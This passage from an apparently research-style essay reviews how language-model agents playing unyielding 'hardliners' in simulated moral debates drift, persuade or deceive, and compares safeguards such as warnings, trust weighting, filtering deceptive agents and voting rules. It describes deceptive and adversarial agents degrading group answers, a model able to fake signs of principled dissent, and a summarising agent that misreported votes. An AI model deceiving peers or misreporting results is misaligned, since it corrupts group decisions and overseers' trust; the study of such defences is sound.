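In the last intervention, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with his behaviour at the start of the conversation and wrote a short instruction for the next reply. None of the interventions stopped the decline. Part of the decline may be natural, because a student who has already described his trouble concentrating might move on to other subjects. A moral position may also last longer than a set of symptoms, since a debate keeps returning to it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models faded back to their usual behaviour in long dialogues, but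 less so when the dialogue focused on the role. But *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research in which instructions to debate made roles less stable.

Training a model for its role makes it somewhat more consistent. In simulations of civic meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how accurately a classifier could identify the speaker of a turn. Between early and late turns, accuracy changed by 0.128 on average for models that had only a prompt, and by 0.080 for models with additional training.

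The Mistral and Elephant Hegemons' roles had failed before the discussion began, so fading can't explain the failure. Training to be agreeable and political leaning could each have caused it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give the same models an equally unyielding role at the opposite political extreme. If that role failed too, political leaning alone could not be the cause.

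### Simulated citizens and real ones

Nobody knows how often real hardliners soften in the same setting, so it is hard to say how much softening is too much for a model playing one. However, two studies compare simulated participants with people who deliberated on the same questions.

Jang and colleagues simulated the 2017 Korean nuclear deliberation. Before the agents had read or discussed anything, their support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% among the real panel. Each agent was given a real respondent's sex, age, province, occupation and party, which was evidently too little to reproduce that person's opinion. Telling each agent its real counterpart's first answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take.

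Personas also vary less than real people with the same demographics. In a separate survey on environmental policy, two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices in 4–8% of cases, while two GPT-6-sol personas with the same characteristics did so in 46–47%. A researcher who specifies only demographics is therefore unlikely to get a stubborn minority by chance.

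In another test, Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied who had supposedly made it. Agents switched sides less often when the argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. When the prompt presented it as the agent's own previous turn, 81–93% switched. This suggests that one conciliatory reply from an agent playing a hardliner could do more to make it abandon its position than anything the other participants write, because the program shows it that reply as its own words in every later round.

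Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, analysed 1,980 runs in which five agents were given a topic from one of 12 real citizens' assemblies. Participants answered a survey in which they rated statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranked possible policies. In two thirds of the runs the agents discussed the topic for two rounds, and in the rest they only answered the survey twice. The agents' discussions scored almost as well as human ones on respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). But before the discussion, the agents' survey answers were only about a third as far apart as people's, with an average distance of 6.5 compared with 18.8.

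Flechtner's main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, does not treat disagreement as a failure:

$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\big|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\big|$$

For each pair of participants, the first correlation ρ measures how similarly they rated the considerations *C*, and the second how similarly they ranked the policies *P*. There are *n*ₚ pairs. If the parent and the hardliner have a correlation of −0.5 on both, they disagree about policy as much as about the reasons. The difference between the correlations is then zero, so the pair doesn't lower the index. The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies, but by only 0.03 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

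Flechtner then tried to create real disagreement in a pilot of 60 discussions. He sorted citizens into five clusters by their survey answers, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent one description. A second model had to be able to identify most of a cluster's defining opinions from its description alone. These descriptions raised the initial distance between agents to 27.7, well above the human average.

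Some of this extra distance may be exaggeration. Each description came from the five statements on which a cluster differed most from the average citizen, and every cluster got one seat regardless of its size. On an energy topic, one of the five clusters was a single citizen out of 29. Giving that citizen's view a fifth of the seats ensures that the group hears it, but the group no longer reflects the proportions of views in the assembly.

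The agents in the pilot kept their conclusions better than their reasons. Their agreement about considerations rose by 0.066, close to the rise of 0.077 among people. Their agreement about policies stayed the same, while among people it rose by 0.104. The prompts encouraged this by telling agents to keep their viewpoint and showing them their earlier answers before the second survey. A simulated hardliner could fail in the same way, by voting as instructed while adopting the other participants' reasons.

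### How a poor persona can discredit a view

*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) used simulated people to raise missing views in a real discussion. Nineteen students met in a citizens' assembly on making their campus more sustainable. A program transcribed their conversation, and GPT-4o created personas of absent people whom the discussion might affect, such as a small business owner or a university maintenance worker. The students read each persona's objections and discussed them. They mostly found this useful, and some of their questions to an expert panel took up the business owners' worries about cost. But they found many of the personas' questions too general, and sometimes disliked personas that seemed self-interested.

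Fulay and Roy warn that poor personas could make participants think less of the views they represent. They raise this as an ethical risk and did not measure it, but a badly played hardliner could plausibly have this effect. If the model turns a religious father's objection to the lessons into a rant, readers may conclude that no thoughtful person objects to them. They may also conclude that a polite conversation is enough to change such fathers' minds if the model makes him agree by the third round. One student also feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them.

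The danger is greatest for people whose views the audience already dislikes, because the audience is unlikely to notice a mistake. Fulay and Roy told their model not to be too polite or positive, which might reduce false agreement but could also make a persona more hostile.

### Checking that the model kept the role

A private questionnaire before the discussion would probably have exposed the Mistral and Elephant Hegemons at once. The researcher should ask the same questions again after each round and keep the answers out of the transcript, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did. It also helps to put the questions to the model without any role. If *x*₀ is that answer, *x*₁ the hardliner's first answer and *x*ₜ his answer after round *t*, the share of the role that remains is

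$$h_t = \frac{x_t - x_0}{x_1 - x_0}$$

Suppose the model alone rates cancelling the lessons 3 out of 10, while as the hardliner it rates this 10 before the discussion and 6.5 afterwards. Then *h* is 3.5/7, or 0.5, so half of the initial difference has disappeared. If *x*₁ is close to *x*₀, the model never took on the role and the ratio means little. Fixing the answers in the prompt, as EXAM did for its extremists, keeps *h* high but doesn't ensure that the agent's arguments match those answers.

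Leins and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can keep answering direct questions in character after their ordinary conversation has drifted, so a questionnaire alone may not show that a model has stopped playing the hardliner. Researchers should compare the hardliner's votes with what it says in the discussion. They can show readers a few of its turns, without its instructions or vote, and ask them to guess the vote. If the readers can't, the hardliner's speech has probably softened or become vague. Votes should come from the agents' own replies, since Ricaud and Galushko's Secretary misreported some of them. General scores for discussion quality can't replace this comparison. In Jang and colleagues' debates, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on respect, justification and responsiveness as groups in which about half the members did.

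Neither check can show whether the role resembled real people. Flechtner had a language model check the personas, and Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they did not ask the people their personas portrayed. For the school debate, a researcher could mix the hardliner's statements with real ones from published interviews and show them, unlabelled, to several parents who object to the lessons. The parents could mark the statements that no one they know would make, and say which of their own reasons are missing. They may prefer a flattering portrait, so the researcher should ask whether the hardliner resembles people they know rather than whether they like him.

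## When does refusing to move help the group?

Most experiments on stubborn agents gave the agent a wrong answer to defend, so its influence could only do harm. But a participant who refuses to move can also be right, and that refusal may then be needed to correct the group's mistake.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) had three models from different developers debate 1,754 questions with known answers. On 686 questions, the debate ended with two models against one, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%). If the group had sided with the dissenter whenever it was right, accuracy would have risen from 74.3% to 84.3%. But always siding with the dissenter would have given the wrong answer in the other three quarters of these splits.

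*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* examined how such groups correct themselves. Three agents each assigned a role to every player in a logic puzzle, then discussed the players one at a time. After each discussion, every agent could revise its answer for that player, and a majority vote settled the role. Groups solved 17% of the four-player puzzles before debating and 69% afterwards.

Agents that started a round in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority seldom corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Yet these corrections had the strongest positive association with the group's final accuracy, especially on harder puzzles.

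The vote explains part of this. When two of three agents are wrong, a single correction reverses the result, whereas a correction by a lone wrong agent leaves it unchanged. The agents that corrected themselves were also in the majority, so the finding mainly shows the value of being willing to change an answer. A dissenter who is right has to hold out long enough for the others to reconsider, but this achieves little if they never do.

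*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) varied how readily agents gave way. The prompts ranged from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and disagrees when it has reason to, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. In debates without a judge, groups made up only of peacemakers did worst and mixed groups did best. The troublemakers could still change their minds, so this result supports including agents that think independently rather than agents that refuse to move.

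The measure of failure also needs care on moral questions, where a lasting disagreement may be better than a false consensus. It is the share of debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, but do not end with every agent right. This was 27–52% in groups of three without a judge. A debate counts as a failure even if the agent that was right never gave in but persuaded nobody.

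### When holding out prevents agreement

Holding out does more harm when any agreement is better than none. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network and had them choose between red and blue for up to 50 rounds. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same colour, those who preferred it received £0.20 and the rest received £0.15. Otherwise nobody received anything. Agents saw their neighbours' choices, and in some conditions they could also send messages. The six open models agreed in only 7.6% of games, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which played in fewer conditions, agreed in 71%.

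Jones and colleagues counted a move as stubborn if an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves per round were less likely to end in agreement, with a correlation of −0.44. This doesn't show how much stubbornness prevents agreement, because failing to agree partly means differing from neighbours, so some correlation would appear whatever caused the failure.

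The researchers also remark that stubborn moves can help a network out of a deadlock, though they did not measure this. Suppose the network has split into a red cluster and a blue one. Most agents match most of their neighbours, so following the majority keeps both clusters in place. An agent in the red cluster that switched to blue might start to break the deadlock. The researchers would count this as a stubborn move, even though the agent changed its choice. A hardliner is willing to differ from its neighbours but would not make this move, because it requires switching.

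The agents gain only by agreeing, as in the naming game, but the parent in the school debate may reasonably prefer no decision to one that wrongs her child.

### Consistent minorities among people

Psychologists have studied unyielding minorities since the 1960s. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research, beginning with an experiment that Serge Moscovici and colleagues published in 1969. Groups of six, each including two confederates of the experimenters, named the colour of blue slides. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four members said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. The figure was 1.25% when the confederates said "green" only two thirds of the time, and 0.25% in groups without confederates.

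Consistency mattered, but the participants still rejected the minority's answer more than nine times out of ten. In a similar experiment in 1976, participants answered "green" 10.07% of the time when facing a consistent minority of two and 40.16% of the time when facing a consistent majority of four.

Moscovici thought that minorities had their main effect in private. In *Studies in Social Influence*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) argue that people who disagree with a majority compare answers without looking again at the object, whereas a persistent minority makes them check whether it might be right. To test whether this changes what people see, they had a confederate call the slides green and asked students to name the colour of the afterimage each slide left on a white screen. The afterimage is yellow-orange for blue and red-purple for green. Reports shifted towards red-purple only when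 the students believed that most people saw the slides as blue, which made the confederate's "green" a minority view. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

Replications cast doubt on their explanation. One found the shift with both majorities and minorities, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Martin (1995), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, used a slide that was unambiguously blue. Afterimages shifted whether the source was a majority or a minority, but they shifted towards the normal afterimage of blue. This suggests that hearing a strange answer made people look harder at the slide but didn't convert them to that answer.

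The broader claim that minorities have more influence in private has better support. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1994 synthesis of 97 experiments on minority influence. According to Butera and colleagues, the synthesis found that minorities generally changed private and indirect answers more than public ones. But majorities changed private views too, contrary to Moscovici's theory. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latané and Wolf, 1981) had already proposed that majorities and minorities influence people by the same process, in which influence depends on the strength, immediacy and number of its sources.

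A minority can also be too rigid. In experiments on issues such as ecology and immigration, groups that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of extreme positions usually had less direct influence than groups that were "rather" in favour of some of them. A few studies found that dogmatic minorities drove people away from their position. Prislin (2022) concludes in *Minority Influence* that minorities prevail only in a narrow set of circumstances and must seem open-minded while standing firm.

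Dissent can improve a group's thinking even when the dissenters are wrong. In a 1983 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, participants had to say which of six drawings contained a given figure. Those who heard a minority's answers found more correct drawings that nobody had pointed out than those who heard a majority's, whether or not the minority was right. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, one of the experimenters, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees the others to think.

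Something similar may happen among language models. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed one model among six other agents. In one version of the test, Llama 3 70B conformed in 69.9% of cases when all six agreed and in 32.6% when only three did. The rate dropped sharply as soon as the majority shrank from six to five. An agent that refuses to join the others might therefore help a second agent resist the majority, even if the two disagree with each other. This may help the group, since *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did worse in unguided debate, partly because they conformed, than when they corrected themselves alone.

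Nemeth thinks a real dissenter stimulates a group far more than someone playing devil's advocate. A model instructed to be a hardliner is always playing a part, so the benefits of dissent among people may not carry over to models. But the other agents don't have to know about its instructions.

### May one hold firm against equals?

Even if dissent helps a group, the dissenter may not be justified in believing that she is right. Philosophers ask what people should do when they disagree with someone who seems equally competent. In David Christensen's example from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other's answer just by citing her own calculation, because that calculation is what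 they disagree about.

Adam Elga states a precise version of the conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before working on a question, you could estimate your chance of being right if you and another person disagreed about it. Elga says that once you do disagree, this estimate should be your confidence that you are right. If you thought the other person was as reliable as you, it is one half.

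Thomas Kelly defends the steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence and arguments. If one person has assessed these correctly and the other has made a mistake, the first may keep her view, even though the two are usually equally reliable. The difficulty is that the person who made the mistake will also think he assessed them correctly.

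The conciliatory view can weigh heavily against a lone dissenter. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and each person has an independent 80% chance of being right. If one disagrees with the other four, the odds that she is right are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2^4}{0.2 \times 0.8^4} = \frac{1}{64}$$

But if the other four always make the same mistakes, the lone dissenter is as likely to be right as they are. Batra and colleagues' agents shared nearly all their mistakes after a long debate. So even on the conciliatory view, an agent that disagrees with four copies of one model has much less reason to give way than a person who disagrees with four independent people.

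People in a moral dispute may not regard one another as equally reliable. Elga points out that opponents on abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each may think the other less reliable on the whole subject. In that case, the conciliatory view does not require them to move toward each other's positions. This allows the parent in the school debate to keep her view, but it also allows the hardliner to dismiss everyone who doesn't share his faith.

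### A reformer who would not retreat

William Lloyd Garrison, an American journalist, demanded the immediate abolition of slavery when most white Americans opposed it. In the first issue of his newspaper, *The Liberator*, in January 1831, he promised not to "retreat a single inch" and said he had no wish to write with moderation. Any deliberation that rewarded compromise would have put him at a serious disadvantage to people who wanted to end slavery slowly or not at all, yet almost everyone now thinks he was right.

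Examples like this can make unyielding minorities look wiser than they usually are. Prislin warns against romanticising them, since disastrous movements such as Nazism also began as minorities. Garrison's case shows only that refusing to move does not by itself distinguish a reformer from a fanatic.

One could reply that Garrison, unlike hardliners, gave reasons and answered objections, and this is largely true. He argued from the Declaration of Independence and the Bible, and he regularly reprinted defences of slavery in his newspaper. He attacked a plan to resettle Black Americans in Africa by quoting its supporters' publications. He had also changed his mind, and he used the same first issue to withdraw his earlier support for gradual abolition. His position changed greatly after 1829, but someone who followed him only from 1831 would see a man who never moved on the question.

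But defenders of slavery gave reasons too. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh wrote books arguing that enslaved people were better off than free workers in the North. A rule that participants must argue for their views would have admitted him. It might also have excluded people whom slavery had denied an education, although they knew more about slavery than either writer. The rule therefore separates Garrison from a hardliner who refuses to argue, but not from an articulate opponent who was badly wrong.

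### Signs of principled dissent

He and colleagues tried to predict from the record of a debate whether the lone dissenter was right. They used 22 clues, including whether the dissenter had kept its position throughout, introduced new arguments or found an error in the majority's reasoning. GPT-4o judged the quality of the reasoning, and a statistical classifier weighed all the clues. To evaluate the decisions to overturn a majority, the researchers calculated

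$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{correct reversals} - \text{wrong reversals}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Of the reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. The researchers chose the classifier's threshold for each dataset to maximise net gain, which may inflate this figure. A language model that read the debates and ruled on them directly sided with more correct dissenters, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that the group did worse than with a plain vote.

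Training the classifier required debates with known answers, so the same method would not work for moral questions. Researchers can still look for signs that a participant is weighing reasons, whether or not the participant is right.

One sign that a refusal to move helps the group is that the participant answers objections. A fluent model can write a plausible reply to anything, so the researcher should run the same round once with strong objections and once with weak ones. An agent that weighs reasons should find the strong objections harder to answer, and perhaps concede part of them. This test can be unfair to people who have good reasons but express them badly.

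The researcher can also ask what would change the participant's mind. Suppose a father says he would accept the lessons if he could inspect the materials first. The researcher can continue the debate by having the school agree, and see whether he keeps his word. In a second run, the school should offer slightly less than he asked for, because a model that has dropped its role might accept anything. But people with firm moral convictions may be unable to name such a condition. Garrison could hardly have said what would make slavery acceptable, and that doesn't count against him. Asking about the factual claims and practical proposals that surround a conviction is fairer.

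Another test is whether participants apply their standards to themselves. If a man wants the school to teach only his religion but objects when a school with a different majority excludes it, he has to explain the difference. But a sincere fanatic might accept the exclusion. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so consistent that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish.

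A language model can imitate all these signs. A model instructed to appear reasonable but never concede can answer every objection politely, name a condition for conceding that nobody could meet, and claim to hold itself to the same rule. Rerunning a round with different reasons is harder for a model to game than a reading of a single transcript, but a model could also learn to make small concessions that leave its main position unchanged.

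People who hold out often suffer for it, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. In 1835, for example, a mob dragged the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison through the streets of Boston. Prislin notes that Moscovici's theory attributes part of a minority's influence to its willingness to risk reprisals. A model risks nothing by repeating its position for ten rounds, so its persistence is much weaker evidence of conviction.

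When researchers prompt an agent to be a hardliner, they already know why it won't change its position. They need these tests more for agents that become stubborn without being instructed to, as GPT-4.1 did in the Reddit disputes. Such an agent may have the better argument, or it may just be repeating its first answer.

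## Which safeguards let hardliners be heard without deciding the outcome?

A designer who can't tell whether an unyielding participant is a reformer or a fanatic can still limit that participant's effect on the result. The hardliner in the school debate can affect it by swaying the other five and through his own weight in the final vote or average. Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested on language models target an adversary's influence on the other participants. They also come from experiments with known answers, where silencing the adversary counts as a success. Silencing the hardliner would defeat the purpose of a simulated moral debate, because the designer included him so that the others would hear him.

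### Warning the other agents

The easiest safeguard to add is a warning in the ordinary agents' prompts that someone may try to mislead them. Amayuelas and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA with all five of their models. Warned groups were generally more accurate and agreed less with the adversary, though not with every model, and the researchers concluded that a simple warning is not enough.

A warning can be used in debates that have no answer key, such as moral ones. A researcher can measure its effect by counting how many citizens adopt the hardliner's position with and without it. A lower count with the warning could mean that the citizens have become more careful about weak arguments, or that they have stopped listening to anyone who disagrees with them. Giving the same warning in a debate without a hardliner would help to distinguish these explanations. If the citizens ignore good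 arguments from one another there too, the warning has made them suspicious of everybody.

The warning's wording is also a problem. In a factual debate the warning is accurate, because the adversary is defending an answer the experimenter chose for it. But a father who wants the lessons cancelled may be sincere, and a prompt that calls him a manipulator would then misrepresent him to the other agents. It would be fairer to tell the citizens that some participants may never change their minds and that the discussion can end without agreement. Amayuelas and colleagues did not test such a warning.

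### More agents, or firmer ones

When Abedini and colleagues increased their groups from four agents to eight, always with one adversary, the attack success rate generally fell across the five model families they tested. The extra agents helped most where the adversary already had a weak position, and they could not fully offset an adversary at the hub.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, adding agents should reduce a hardliner's influence when it lowers the share of attention the hardliner receives. In a fully connected group, the hardliner's weight in the other agents' beliefs depends on their susceptibility (ψ) and on that share, but not directly on group size. With ψ = 0.5 and equal attention, the weight is 0.17 in a group of six and 0.08 in a group of twelve. If the hardliner still gets a fifth of everyone's attention in the larger group, because it is loud or because the others keep answering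 it, its weight stays at 0.17.

Extra agents also add a lot of reading. When every agent reads every other agent's message, six agents read 30 messages per round in total and twelve read 132. Copies of one model add less than their number suggests, since Batra and colleagues found that three agents could be worth little more than one independent opinion after a long debate. A designer who relies on numbers for protection should add citizens with different starting views, ideally running on different models.

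The alternative is to make the existing agents harder to sway. Abedini and colleagues prompted ordinary agents to be more stubborn, more persuasive or both. Persuasiveness gave the most consistent protection, and combining it with stubbornness produced the lowest attack success rates. The benefit was more moderate for GPT-5 mini. Ministral 3 14B remained highly vulnerable with every prompt, probably because it struggled to stay in the assigned character.

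Firmness has a cost, which Abedini and colleagues describe as a trade-off between security and consensus. Agents that resist an adversary also resist one another, and a firm agent that happens to be wrong pulls the group towards its mistake. Their equations allow a rough estimate of this cost. In a fully connected group with equal attention, the distance that remains between two ordinary agents *i* and *k* at the end, as a fraction of the distance between their starting beliefs, is

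$$\frac{b_i - b_k}{s_i - s_k} = \frac{1-\psi}{1+\psi/(N-1)}$$

For six agents, lowering ψ from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the hardliner's weight from 0.44 to 0.17, but it also raises the remaining distance between any two citizens from 17% of the original to 45%. That distance would be a serious problem for a group that has to find a common answer, though it might not matter if the group only has to vote.

A more basic objection to using the prompts in a moral simulation is that five citizens with the instructions for highly persuasive agents would resist a hardliner by becoming rather like him. Those instructions forbade words such as "maybe" and "I think" and treated a peer's disagreement as a problem that required action. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates also deadlocked more often when both models were told to convince each other. Reminding each citizen of her starting view seems a milder way to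 get some of the same firmness, and it did keep Jang and colleagues' agents from switching sides. But a citizen who never switches because her prompt keeps restating her view hasn't resisted the hardliner in any interesting sense.

### Keeping the hardliner out of the middle

Designers can control an agent's position in the network more easily than its character. In a star network, where all messages pass through one central agent, an adversary at the edge succeeded far less often than one at the hub. A hardliner should therefore never be the moderator, the summariser or any agent's only source of information.

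Deceptive agents can do as much damage early in a deliberation as they do next to the final decision. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a "mixture of agents" with two layers. Three models in the first layer write answers, three in the second read those and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the second set and decides. The task was to answer hard multiple-choice questions about a long passage that the aggregator could not see. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator and only honest agents, the system got 97.4% right. Three deceptive agents in the second layer reduced this to 64.2%. Putting them in the first layer instead reduced it to 23.2%, even though every agent in the second layer had the passage and the correct answer.

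Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the deceivers in the second layer having seen honest answers first, which weakened their case for the wrong one. When the researchers hid the honest answers, deceivers closer to the aggregator did more harm, as one would expect. A hardliner who opens every round may similarly influence what everyone else says, while one who has just read five thoughtful citizens may soften, which would be a different failure. Randomising the speaking order for each run at least keeps the same person from always benefiting from their place in it.

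A neutral summariser is not a safeguard by itself, because it can exaggerate the hardliner's importance or hide his demand by recording "cancel the lessons" as "some concerns about content". Designers can avoid both problems by letting participants read the original messages. If a summary is unavoidable, a second model could summarise the same round, and the researcher could check, without an answer key, whether the citizens' next answers depend on which summary they read.

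### Weighting agents by their record

The safeguard that worked best in Abedini and colleagues' experiments reduces the attention given to unreliable agents. A system owner outside the debate checks the answers each agent gives before reading anyone else's. In one version, the agents first answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's trust weight is its accuracy squared, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. In another, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner adjusts the weights during the test, using a random fifth of the questions. Each agent's weight then appears beside its messages in the prompts.

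The table gives the attack success rate against a highly stubborn and persuasive adversary, averaged over the network positions and both sets of questions.

| Model | No defence | Weights adjusted during the test | Weights from warm-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
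| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Warm-up weights cut the rate by at least half in every model. Adjusting the weights during the test worked almost as well for three models, but MiniMax-M2.5 did slightly worse with it than with no defence. Participants can exploit reputations that are fixed after an initial check. The prompts told agents to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones instead of the simple majority, so the results show that agents can follow such an instruction, but not that they would discount an unreliable peer on their own.

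The method needs questions with known answers, because the weights are scores on those questions. A designer could set factual warm-up questions for a moral debate, say on what the law requires of state schools. But knowing the law is a different ability from judging well what the school owes to children of other faiths. The hardliner might have studied the subject for years and get every question right, while a citizen with little schooling would lose influence over a decision about her own child.

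Basing trust on agreement with the majority, instead of on an answer key, penalises dissenters whether or not they had good reasons. Suppose one agent agreed with the majority on nine of ten earlier questions and another on three. Squaring these shares gives the first a weight of 0.81 and the second 0.09, so the first has nine times as much influence. The dissenter's reduced influence then makes the next majority larger, which lowers her score again. This method would also fail to prevent capture, since a hardliner who had won over three of the five citizens would start gaining trust himself.

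*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate designs, describes systems that weight agents by their confidence or by how consistent their answers stay from round to round. Neither method needs an answer key, but both would favour a hardliner, which is always confident and never changes its answer.

### Removing the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues developed four defences that work without access to the correct answers. The defences were partly inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, in which repeated lotteries and secret votes kept any one family from controlling the result. They were tested on the hardest case, in which each agent was given only part of the passage, the aggregator was Mixtral 8x22B, and one deceptive agent was placed next to the aggregator. Accuracy was 92% when every agent was honest.

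| Defence | Accuracy with one deceptive agent |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Sort the answers into two groups by similarity and tell the aggregator which group each belongs to | 55% |
| Have the aggregator decide from different subsets of the answers, then take a majority vote | 61% |
| Have it decide from different subsets, then drop the smaller group of decisions | 80% |
| Sort the answers into two groups and drop the smaller group | 82% |

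The plain vote over subsets may be weak because the deceptive answer appears in most of them. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, so if the aggregator used all of them, the deceptive answer was present in four of its seven decisions.

The ranking is discouraging for someone simulating a moral debate, because the two most effective defences discard minority answers, and the one that kept every answer in view and only labelled it recovered the least. In the school debate, dropping the smaller group of answers would remove the hardliner before the moderator read him. It would also remove an abolitionist from an assembly that mostly accepted slavery, or the two citizens in the minority when five split three to two. With only three answers to sort into two groups, this method has to drop one even if nobody is deceiving anyone.

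Filtering out a deceptive agent is worth it on factual questions, because in Wolf and colleagues' tests it raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though the aggregator lost the part of the passage that only this agent had read. A moral question has no comparable score to weigh against what the group loses, such as the only account of how the lessons portray a minority faith. The labelling defence and the plain vote over subsets filter nobody out, so the hardliner can still be heard under both. Labelling might be more useful in a debate where the labels lead people to look for the disagreement, but Wolf and colleagues tested it only as a way of finding correct answers.

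### Do voting rules help?

Filtering decides who reaches the ballot, but the decision rule also affects how much one unyielding participant can do. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three rules required agents to converge on one solution, with agreement from more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them. Under the other four, agents discussed for three rounds and then voted. Each debate had three agents with expert personas, none of them adversarial, answering questions with known answers. In the main experiment, all three ran on Llama 3 8B.

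Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on average in reasoning tasks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher in knowledge tasks. The reasoning figure averages gains of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that need several steps. The large gain on the mysteries did not appear with the 70B model, and Kaesberg and colleagues attribute it to the smaller model's failure to follow the prompt under consensus rules. These results therefore give no strong reason to prefer either family of rules, and accuracy isn't the concern in a moral debate.

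In that study, 59% of debates under approval voting, where each agent can support as many solutions as it likes, ended without a decision because the agreeable agents approved nearly everything and the solutions tied. A single hardliner would break such a tie and so decide the outcome. If five citizens each approve all three options and the hardliner approves only cancelling the lessons, cancelling wins with six votes to five for each of the others.

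Cumulative voting, in which each agent divides 25 points among the options, has a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose five citizens each give 10 points to keeping the lessons, 10 to letting parents inspect the materials and 5 to cancelling. The totals are 50, 50 and 25. The hardliner then puts all 25 of his points on cancelling and produces a three-way tie. Under a simple vote, he would have one vote out of six. Unanimity is the worst rule for this purpose because it gives him a veto, a danger Kaesberg and colleagues also mention.

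They also found that agents did better when they formed their own answers first. In ordinary debates, later speakers tended to polish the first speaker's solution. Having every agent write an independent draft before reading the others raised accuracy on multi-step questions by an average of 3.3 points. Letting agents see only one another's solutions from the previous round, with no discussion, raised it by 7.4 points. The first change suits a moral debate well, but the second would remove much of the exchange that the simulation is meant to show.

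### Private ballots, and a voice without a vote

An independent first answer can also serve as a private ballot. The program collects each citizen's position before and after the debate without showing it to the others. This reveals when citizens repeat the group's view in public but keep their own in private. It does not protect them from being swayed, since many of Huang and colleagues' agents came to give the false answer even in private. Ni and Zou's experiments suggest that showing a citizen her first ballot again later makes her hold her position more or less firmly, depending on the model, so the program should handle this the same way in every run.

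The hardliner's own ballot is a separate matter. A designer can let him speak in every round and then count only the other five. Here is an invented example. Five citizens rate their support for cancelling the lessons from 0 to 1, and without the hardliner their average ends at 0.30. In a second run he takes part and stays at 1.0. The five now average 0.46, and all six average 0.55. If *b̄*₀ is the citizens' average without him, *b̄*₅ their average with him, *b̄*₆ the average of all six and *s*ₐ his own position, the rise splits into two parts:

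$$\bar b_6 - \bar b_0 = (\bar b_5 - \bar b_0) + \frac{s_a - \bar b_5}{6} = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25$$

The other five agents changing their positions accounts for 0.16 of the shift. The hardliner's own vote accounts for 0.09, and would do so even if the other agents had ignored the hardliner. Letting the hardliner speak but not vote therefore removes the 0.09 and leaves the 0.16.

In a real assembly, taking away someone's vote because he refuses to argue would be a serious exclusion, and Gutmann and Thompson's emphasis on inclusion counts against it. In a simulation it does no harm, since the researcher can calculate the result with and without his vote from the same ballots. If hardliners make up about 5% of the public that the simulation represents, the designer can also let one speak as much as anyone else but give his ballot a weight of 5%. The average then becomes 0.95 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 1.0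 = 0.487, less than 0.03 higher than without his vote.

Taking the median instead of the mean is another safeguard applied to the vote. Suppose the five citizens would end at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 without the hardliner, and each ends 0.16 higher with the hardliner present.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Five citizens, run without him | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five citizens, run with him | 0.46 | 0.46 |
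| All six | 0.55 | 0.51 |

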